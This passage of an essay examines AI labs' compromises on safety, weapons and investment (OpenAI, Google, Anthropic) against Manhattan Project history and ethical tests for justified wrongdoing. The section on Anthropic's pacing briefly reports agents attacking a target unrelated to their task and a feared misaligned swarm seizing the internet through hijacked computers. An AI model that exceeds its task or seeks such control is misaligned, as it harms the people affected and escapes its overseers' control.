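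The authorities made it hard for Joseph Rotblat to leave the Manhattan Project. Security officers had a thick dossier that made him out to be a spy, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement. An interview summary from Digital Commonwealth says that officials nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true but was not why he left. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

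Rotblat's essay also describes why others stayed. The most common reason was strong curiosity about whether the calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared that saying so would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought all these scientists, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let somebody else decide what to do with their work.

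Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said decades later that he had joined because of Germany, and that when Germany surrendered it didn't occur to him to reconsider. Robert Wilson, who led a research division there, had organized a meeting about the bomb's effect on civilization. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him that the work should go on because the world needed to know about the weapon before it designed the United Nations. Wilson later said he could not understand why he had not walked away after the German surrender, except that nobody around him was talking about leaving. Oppenheimer said the laboratory never worked harder than in the weeks between that surrender and Hiroshima.

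Some of the new reasons were good. The war with Japan was killing people every day, and a scientist could sincerely believe the bomb would end it sooner. But few of those who stayed seem to have asked whether they would have joined for the new reason, and by then they had colleagues, half-finished experiments and a test date.

A larger group tried to limit how the government used the bomb. Leo Szilard had helped start the American program in 1939 by drafting the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German research. In July 1945 he drafted a petition to President Truman. The petition said that the scientists had feared a German atomic attack and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. It asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral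 responsibilities involved. Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed the final version. Groves delayed it, and Truman almost certainly never read it.

Edward Teller, at Los Alamos, declined to sign Szilard's petition. He wrote to Szilard that the only hope was to let people see what the weapon could do, and that using it in combat might even be the best way to convince them that another war would be fatal. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that month, 46 percent favored a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Only 15 percent wanted to use it in whatever way was most effective. So many of those who stayed still cared about their original purpose, but by then they could only make requests about how the bomb would be used.

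The parallel with AI labs is loose. Rotblat's colleagues worked for a government at war, and the army could have replaced any of them, whereas an AI company's leaders can stop their own project. Secrecy also kept the scientists from discussing their reasons together. Many did not know in December 1944 what Rotblat knew about Germany, and because he couldn't explain why he was leaving, nobody could follow his example. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could tell everyone on X why he was leaving Anthropic. But secrecy doesn't explain why hardly anyone left Los Alamos after May 1945, when everyone there knew that Germany had lost.

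The biggest difference favors the labs, because their rivals are real, whereas the German bomb turned out not to exist. If Anthropic's leaders keep building because others are building, they are closer to Rotblat in the middle of 1944, who had growing doubts but couldn't rule out a competitor, than to a physicist who kept working after the Germans had given up.

### OpenAI's charter and its need for capital

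In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

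Less than a year later, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while serving its mission. To limit the compromise, OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

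The cap lasted until the restructuring of October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. In May of that year, Sam Altman had written that capped profits made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. The company also needed far more money than it had expected. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

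OpenAI compromised in 2019 because it needed capital, and it has needed more every year since. On that account its reason never weakened, so its failure to return to its original nonprofit structure differs from the physicists' failure to leave. It suggests instead that when a company compromises to keep up in a race, the amount of money it needs depends on its rivals, who are also raising money. OpenAI's one partial retreat, over the nonprofit's control, came when public officials had a say.

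The charter's promise to assist a rival survived the restructuring, but it has become hard to apply. OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is careful enough and close enough to AGI. Altman's argument about many AGI companies also weakens the promise, because with several contenders close together, it is unclear which one OpenAI should help. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind ever pulled clearly ahead and OpenAI kept competing, it would have to argue that the leader was not safety-conscious or admit that it had broken its promise.

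### Google's exclusion of weapons

Google made its promise under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and weapons. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

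On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security." In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any category of use.

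Hassabis had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's change doesn't necessarily break that pledge, since a company can work with an army without building such weapons. But it is much harder for an employee or a journalist to tell when the company has broken a promise of appropriate oversight than when it has violated a list of banned uses.

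Google's case for the change is serious. If democracies need AI to defend themselves, a blanket refusal by one of their best laboratories makes that harder, and other AI companies had already begun to take military work. Rotblat made the same argument to himself in 1939, about a different enemy. Nobody at Google has said what changes in the world would lead it to restore the exclusion. Staff pressure also seems to have become less effective. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google loosened its rules the next year.

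### What Anthropic has bound itself to

Anthropic's case is still unfolding. The company dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, but within months it began to argue for slowing down.

Anthropic made its first proposal in June, saying it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs" near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). In The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that a lone pause would be easier to carry out but said it would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. OpenAI instead said that week, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026),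 that decisions about pace should not be left to any one lab.

By September, Amodei had two new reasons for urgency. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after a target unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Anthropic committed on its own to only one of his three steps, the outside evaluators, and the other two depended on rivals or governments.

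Amodei went further in the November sequel, outlining a law and listing things Anthropic had already done as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework." The table separates the steps Anthropic can take alone from those that depend on others.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic; work has begun |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic, as an experiment |
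| Next pretraining run moved from November to January | Anthropic, which may extend the delay |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | Legislators |
| Power to block models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Legislators |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Other companies in democracies, with government help |
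| Limits that also cover China | Governments |

No law or contract that Anthropic has made public would stop it from reversing the first four. The delay has some substance, though. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to work that includes alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

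ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. A one-day price change can have many causes, but this one gives no sign that investors saw six weeks as a serious sacrifice.

The sequel's position on state law looks like a real change from the October draft bill. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening liability. The company had said the same in June, and it returned to this position after heavy criticism. Whether the change lasts will depend on what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for when the new Congress starts writing bills.

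### What it kept building

Anthropic kept improving its models while it waited for others to agree to slow down. In December, Jared Kaplan published charts of the company's progress since the first Claude. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, identifies three points near the end as unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. The September and November models date from the month of Amodei's call to slow down or later, though their training may have begun before it.

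Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI and where its computing power goes. Anthropic said it would expect these figures to shift "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier," which suggests they wouldn't shift much without it.

The outside evaluators can check some of this. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible concern for a company that wants the field to slow down, but the redactions also protect trade secrets. METR could still say what kinds of evidence it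 had to leave out.

### Measuring whether a lab has slowed

A promise to slow down AI development means little unless someone can measure its speed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed one way to measure it. He included OpenAI's own figures, though he knew they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss on a text of *N* tokens is the average

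−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as uncertain as a coin toss.

Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

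The figures support agreeing quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. At the new rate, six weeks of progress equals roughly ten months at the old one. If Anthropic's pace is roughly similar, Amodei has a point about his delay. But a company that postpones a training run can keep improving its methods and train a better model in January, which would recover some of the lost time.

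Kaplan (2026) answered by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

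Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models both have a total loss of 130 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, so the second looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a shared test, and OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code.

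Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a limit on pre-training perplexity would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game it (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). A limit on computing power also has problems. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

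### How rivals and critics answered

OpenAI has moved some way toward Anthropic's position. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Altman told employees in September that the company was considering slowing down. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI announced a delay to its next flagship model, similar to Anthropic's, hours after Amodei's November essay appeared. In the statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

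This is better evidence for the race to the top than Altman's quick praise in September, because a company gives something up when it delays. The timing suggests that OpenAI had already decided, perhaps for the same reasons, and chose the day to announce it, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI was copying Anthropic. Either way, it weakens the claim that if one company slows down, its rivals will pull ahead.

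Critics think the steps are far too small. Häggström wants the company to stop by itself and raise the alarm, a position its supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness." He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever others do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have replied to him. Häggström's principle is hard to dispute if one company's stopping would delay the disaster. Amodei disputes that it would, and he thinks a well-run company can make the risk very small.

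*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this draws others into both races. CA23 expects that if Anthropic does plan to use its lead to pause, that lead will be less than a month.

### What would count as turning back

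The principle Anthropic would return to is the one in its 2023 policy, that it would stop training when its safeguards fell behind. Its leaders have given two main reasons for not slowing down. The first was that early models were too weak for anyone to learn much from a pause, which Amodei says is no longer true. The second is that rivals would carry on, which still holds, though OpenAI's delay has weakened it.

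The clearest test would therefore come if Anthropic's rivals agreed to slow down on terms that outsiders could check. If Anthropic then slowed down too, at a real loss of revenue, it would have turned back as its leaders say they intend to. If it found a new objection, it would look more like Los Alamos in the summer of 1945. The most likely objection would be about China. Amodei made that objection harder to use in September, when he proposed limits among companies in democracies that would not have to wait for a global agreement.

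If no agreement comes and Anthropic keeps building, the evidence will be harder to interpret. The company could be waiting sincerely for a condition that never arrives, or it could be stalling, as the Bolsheviks did. Some actions would count in its favor even without an agreement. It could extend the January delay after a rival had begun training, and say what result in security or alignment it was waiting for. It could adopt the 60-day wait before any law required it. Over a year or so, its models, including unreleased ones, could start improving more slowly in loss and capability while its rivals' models did not slow down.

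Holding back public releases would not be enough if Anthropic kept improving stronger models internally, because the danger Amodei describes comes from AI that speeds up AI research, which can happen without a public release. Supporting a law that never passes or slowing down because of a chip shortage would not be enough either. Starting the next training run on schedule in January would keep the promise Amodei made in November, but it would count as a return to the 2023 principle only if Anthropic also showed that its safeguards had caught up.

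## Tests for a justified compromise, applied to three decisions

When a lab makes a compromise, nobody can know whether the lab will later turn back. Philosophers who think leaders may sometimes do wrong for a good cause have therefore proposed conditions that people can check at the time. A former OpenAI researcher has proposed some for AI.

### How grave and how near the danger must be

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer used the term "supreme emergency" for a danger so grave and so near that leaders may override the rights of innocent people to avert it. His example was the British bombing of German cities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the likelihood of a Nazi victory justified deliberately killing German civilians until about the end of 1941, although killing them was still gravely immoral. The later raids were much the same, but he thought they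 no longer had that justification and judged them simply immoral, as he did the atomic attacks on Japan.

Human extinction is certainly a grave enough danger, but it is harder to show that it is near and that a compromise would help avert it. A lab that builds frontier models also adds to the danger it fears, whereas bombing German cities didn't make a Nazi victory more likely. The lab therefore has to remove more danger than it adds.

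Labs also warn that authoritarian governments could use AI to dominate everyone else, which threatens people's way of life more than their lives. C.A.J. Coady, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, criticizes Walzer for treating these two dangers as the same, since communities have often adapted to foreign rule. Igor Primoratz finds Walzer's standard too vague and proposes a stricter one, "moral disaster," under which deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong." If these critics are right, the fear of losing a race to China justifies much less than the fear of extinction does.

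Walzer distrusted terrorists who said they had no alternative. Their last resort, he wrote, "has only a notional finality," because they had not tried everything else. Coady points out that Walzer was less suspicious of governments. Walzer also imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s to stop the Holocaust. He thought the attacks might have been excusable if they had been likely to work, but that success was very unlikely. Even the highest stakes don't excuse a wrong that has little chance of achieving its purpose.

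### Agreements that nothing can justify

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) calls an agreement a rotten compromise if it sets up or preserves an inhuman regime, meaning one that treats people cruelly and humiliates them. He thinks nobody should make such an agreement, "come what may." He approves of most other political compromises and would accept some shabby ones for the sake of peace.

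Margalit thinks the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, was rotten mainly because Hitler was a party to it. Neville Chamberlain sincerely wanted peace, but that did not redeem the agreement. Margalit considers the United States Constitution rotten because of its terms, which protected slavery and required free states to return people who had escaped. He holds the framers responsible because abolition was already a "live option" in their time.

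Margalit makes a possible exception for coercion, such as when an inhuman regime has nuclear weapons and every available choice is worse than the existing situation. A lab might say the race coerces it in the same way, but its founders chose to enter. Commonweal objects that the ban is less simple than it sounds. Margalit finds compromise with Stalin's Soviet Union more acceptable than compromise with Nazi Germany, so he does some weighing even among inhuman regimes.

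### Helping with a wrong, and getting out of one

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with experience of humanitarian work, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to do that weighing in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They judge a person who contributes to someone else's wrong by how bad the wrong is, how much she contributes, and how responsible she is for contributing, which depends on whether she acted freely and knew what she was helping with. They roughly multiply these factors, so a tiny contribution to a terrible wrong may carry little blame. They add blame if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

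On this account, blame counts against an act but doesn't always rule it out. A prison doctor who treats torture victims may help the torturers by keeping the victims alive to be tortured again. She may still be right to stay if the victims want her care.

Coady's own contribution is "extrication morality," which he developed in writing about nuclear deterrence. Suppose a new leader inherits an unjust war and wants to end it. Withdrawing overnight might abandon people who need protection or be politically impossible, so she may have to keep fighting for a while. Coady permits this only as part of getting out. She must also change whatever led to the war, for instance by removing belligerent officials or rethinking alliances. Without such efforts, Coady writes, a plea of necessity "should ring hollow." He also applies this to people trapped by their own past decisions, so a lab's founders could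 appeal to it even though they chose to join the race.

The encyclopedia also discusses the philosopher Victor Tadros's claim that someone may join a war she knows is unjust in order to make her side fight with more restraint. The argument for a careful lab joining the AI race is similar. Coady doubts that one soldier could do enough good to outweigh the wrongs an army would demand of her, and he has more sympathy for a conscript who does what he can. A leading lab has far more influence than a soldier, but unlike a conscript, it chose to take part.

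### Saunders's principles for the AGI race

William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before he resigned. He wanted rules that would guide even biased, misinformed or deceived people well. He defines racing as a company doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people, in the belief that the world will be better off if the company wins.

His eight principles tell people in this position to:

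- seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for risky decisions;
- impose serious risks only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit;
- have an exit strategy;
- keep checking how close their rivals really are;
- weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing;
- seriously try alternatives, such as negotiation;
- keep power away from anyone who can't be held accountable;
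- notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles, in which case the safest default is to leave.

Saunders would not accept a compromise whose benefits were only 1.1 times as large as its harms, because the calculation could easily be wrong. Ten times might be enough. He also ranks nine kinds of evidence, from mathematical proof down to "vibes." An argument in which independent reviewers find significant holes ranks seventh, and part of Anthropic's February risk report belongs at roughly that level, judging by METR's review.

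This standard may be too demanding. Saunders says he could have accepted the first atomic test because calculations had shown beyond reasonable doubt that it would not ignite the atmosphere. A commenter replied that the calculations were good but did not reach that level of certainty, and that Enrico Fermi and others were still rechecking them on the day of the test.

His exit strategy is more practical. A lab should write down what would make it stop racing, such as a comfortable lead. It could then move its staff from making models more capable to making existing ones more reliable, rather than sending everyone home. The first draft of OpenAI's own safety framework did not say whether the company would release a model at the "critical" level of danger, and a senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI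 should commit to not releasing such a model, and it did.

### Six tests

These proposals overlap enough to yield a short list.

1. Necessity: nothing less wrongful would do, and the people responsible have seriously tried the alternatives.
2. Proportion: the good at stake is much greater than the wrong, with room for error.
3. Chance of success: there is evidence that the compromise will achieve that good.
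4. Authorization: the people who bear the consequences, or bodies that represent them, have agreed.
5. Open admission: those responsible say publicly what they did and what was wrong with it.
6. A stated limit: they say in advance how far they will go and what would make them stop.

People who disagree about dirty hands would also disagree about these tests.

| Position | Would accept | Would reject or doubt |
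|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's case for building | Necessity, proportion, chance of success | A fixed stopping condition; a duty to get permission that rivals also lack |
| Nielsen's lesser evil | Necessity, proportion, chance of success | Admission, since choosing the lesser evil is not wrong |
| Absolute refusal | Authorization, if everyone at risk agreed | Any test that lets good results excuse the act |
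| Walzer's supreme emergency | Necessity, proportion, chance of success, admission | The idea that passing them leaves a leader innocent |
| Thompson's democratic dirty hands | Authorization and admission above all | A leader's private judgment that the rest are met |
| Rotten compromises | Weighing, for ordinary compromises | Any weighing, for rotten ones |
| Lepora and Goodin's weighing | Proportion above all | Any single test as decisive |
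| Extrication morality | Necessity, and a limit tied to a way out | Authorization as enough by itself |
| Principles for the AGI race | All six, with a very high bar for proportion | A company's own word that it has met them |

Coady bases his doubt about authorization on the example of a debt collector. Someone who hires a debt collector has not agreed to let him torture the debtor, even if nothing else would recover the money. Likewise, people who authorize a government or company to do a job have not approved every means of doing it.

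### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 does worst on the authorization test. The board approved the new policy, but the company did not ask the people who had relied on the old one. It could have published a draft and invited objections without revealing anything it needed to keep secret.

It also does poorly on necessity. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the emergency wasn't near in Walzer's sense. Karnofsky answers that a company should fix a bad rule before a crisis forces it to. That is a good prudential reason to revise a policy early, but a company that gives it can't also claim that it had no choice. Anthropic could have kept the pledge until a rival's conduct triggered the exception, though GovAI had doubts about relying on that exception.

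Anthropic gets partial credit on the admission test. It announced and explained the change, but presented it as an improvement. Karnofsky accepted blame, but he was writing for himself rather than for the company.

Anthropic's new policy partly satisfies the test of a stated limit. Its promise to delay when no competitor is close behind is almost the same as Saunders's first condition for leaving a race. He also thinks a lab should stop if changes in the lab or its rivals make it less important that the lab win. Anthropic has published no such condition, and it hasn't said what evidence of danger would make it stop even if its rivals continued.

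Whether dropping the pledge was proportionate depends on what a lone pause would have achieved, and no public evidence settles that. Anthropic gave up something very valuable if Gan's model is even roughly right, but little if Karnofsky is right about how rivals would respond.

Coady's account also makes Anthropic's later conduct relevant. The company's proposals for slowing the whole industry and its transfer of staff to work such as alignment look like steps toward a way out. They strengthen the case for tolerating its continued building now, but they do little to justify a decision it made months before it took these steps.

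### The Gulf investment memo

In a July 2025 Slack message obtained by WIRED, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators." He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on." He had previously argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived, but in the message he said that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it.

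Anthropic (2026) announced in February that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had co-led a $30 billion funding round, and that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had also invested. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs MGX (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX then joined a $65 billion round and bought more shares when Anthropic went public. By the end of the first day of trading, MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion.

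Margalit's ban probably doesn't apply, though he might call the deal shabby. In 2009 he declined to call Iran's government an inhuman regime, though he thought it might become one, and by that standard it would be hard to call Abu Dhabi's inhuman. Owning Anthropic shares also does little to keep an oil-rich monarchy in power. Lepora and Goodin's method gives a similar result. Anthropic acted freely and knew whom it was enriching, but it contributes little to repression in the Gulf and doesn't share its purpose.

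Outsiders can't tell whether the 2025 decision was necessary, because only Anthropic knows what other investors would have offered that summer. Raising the money elsewhere could have been substantially harder without being impossible. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so a refusal would have left both rivals with funds that Anthropic lacked. By November 2026, necessity was a much weaker excuse. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, and a company and its banks have considerable say over who gets shares in such a sale, so Anthropic could have filled it without MGX.

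Amodei's memo comes closer to the admission Walzer wanted than most of what labs have written. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he told his staff, but the public learned of it only through a leak. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objects that Anthropic's May paper about keeping AI out of authoritarian hands did not mention its part-owner in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic was not hiding MGX and the Qatari fund, since it had named both in its February announcement, but it did not repeat in public what its chief executive had said in private about taking such money.

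The memo did include a limit. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that the investment was to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial," and that Amodei recognized later funding rounds could weaken this limit. The limit restricts the investors' power, not their earnings. The founders' voting control makes it unlikely that MGX could direct the company through its shares. Informal influence is harder to rule out, because executives can care what a repeated large investor thinks even if that investor has no vote.

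As for authorization, nobody asked the people who live under these governments, and they have little power to object to what their rulers do with the profits.

### The refusal to lift limits on military use

Early in 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to compromise, and the company refused. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion.

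| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth tells Amodei to accept such a term by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally finds that Claude presents "a significant supply chain risk" |
| March 6 | The department orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
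| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion, 2 to 1 |

In *Anthropic’s Statement on the Department of War’s Demands* (Daily Nous), Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current AI too unreliable to power them, but he allowed that they might one day prove critical to national defense. He had offered to help the department make such weapons more reliable. The limit on weapons could therefore lapse as models improve.

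Refusing to do something usually needs less justification than doing it, so it is more useful to apply the tests to the agreement Anthropic declined. Accepting it would have failed the test of necessity. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, after the department had begun removing its products, so Anthropic did not need to give in to stay at the frontier. Its leaders could not have known this in February, which makes the refusal more impressive. Biddle thinks the dispute gave Anthropic a marketing advantage, and it may have, but the company had little reason to expect one while facing a formal finding that it was a security risk. An "any lawful use" clause would also have failed the test of a stated limit, because it would have left Anthropic with no limits of its own to enforce.

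Authorization is the hard part, because an elected government was asking for the change, and Amodei himself wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions." Critics who say that no company should decide for everyone need not side with the Pentagon here, since declining to supply a service doesn't impose a danger on others the way building a risky model does. Amodei also argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If Congress never considered that possibility, the absence of a ban is weak evidence that citizens agreed to it. The government has a stronger claim to authority over weapons, since deciding how to fight is part of its job.

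The refusal covered only two uses. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, and Biddle says the company has helped the United States bomb Tehran. Anthropic may bear no blame if that war is just, but if it is unjust, the company shares some of the blame on Lepora and Goodin's account, and refusing the two uses doesn't reduce it. The surveillance limit also protects only Americans. Nicolas Delon, commenting under the statement, thought it reflected genuine commitments but wasn't sure that Amodei would object as strongly to lawful but awful uses of Claude against China.

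The refusal also may not have protected anybody, since the department could turn to other suppliers. Williams's George faced the same problem, but he could still say he would not do the work himself.

Fortune (2026) reports that in the weeks after the refusal, Amodei described productive conversations about serving the department within "our two narrow exceptions," and Under Secretary Emil Michael then denied that any negotiation was under way. Anthropic sued. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The next month, the appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in the other case. It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk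 and found "ample support" for excluding Claude.

The appeals court was deciding whether the government had acted within its powers, so its ruling doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to refuse. But it does affect what other companies risk by refusing. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The decision may not last, since Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the decision survives, a smaller lab that depends on government contracts will find it much harder to keep limits like Anthropic's.
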